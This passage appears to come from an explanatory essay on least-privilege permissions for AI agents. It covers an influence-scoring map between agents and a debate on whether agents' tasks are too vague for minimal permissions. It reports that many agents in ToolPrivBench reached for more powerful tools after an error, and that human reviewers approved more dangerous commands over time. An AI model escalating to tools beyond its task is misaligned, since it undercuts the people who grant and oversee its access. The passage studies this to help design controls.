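where *F* runs from 1 to 2 and increases with sensitivity. Suppose that an engineering agent can write to a notes file that a finance agent reads, and the finance agent can also read the payroll. The notes and the payroll have only the whole company in common, so *D* = 0. With *F* = 1.75, the score is 0.875. If both had been in the finance department, one level down, it would have been about 0.22. The map shows an influence whenever the highest such score for a pair of agents reaches a threshold.

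Parisel says that the policy owner has to choose this threshold and that the model doesn't determine it. At 0.5, the map would include the first link but not the second, and at 0.2 it would include both. A link shows only that influence is possible, not that any data has moved or that one agent can command the other. Least autonomy can find dangerous combinations without information about the task, but without that information it can't show which of them the task needs.

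### Employees' jobs are vague too

A natural reply to the sceptic is that employees' jobs were never well defined either. An accountant's contract doesn't determine the smallest set of permissions she needs, but nobody concludes that she should have administrator access. Noyan adds that companies assigned permissions by role because adjusting them for every task would have taken too much staff time. Agents are easier to govern than employees in this respect, Noyan argues, because their tasks arrive as text and software can estimate the permissions each one needs in a fraction of a second.

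The reply refutes the second premise. Least privilege has been useful to organisations that knew only roughly what a job required, so it can't depend on there being a unique smallest set of permissions. But those organisations granted more permissions than the job needed, which was tolerable mainly because most employees never used the extra ones. Agents are less dependable about leaving extra permissions unused, since many of those tested in ToolPrivBench turned to a more powerful tool after an error.

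Earlier budget schemes for employees relied partly on people's wish to avoid an audit, but Parkinson and his co-authors point out that an agent has no such fear. An employee who isn't sure whether "we're done" means closing issue 745 can ask Ruth. An agent can ask too, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.
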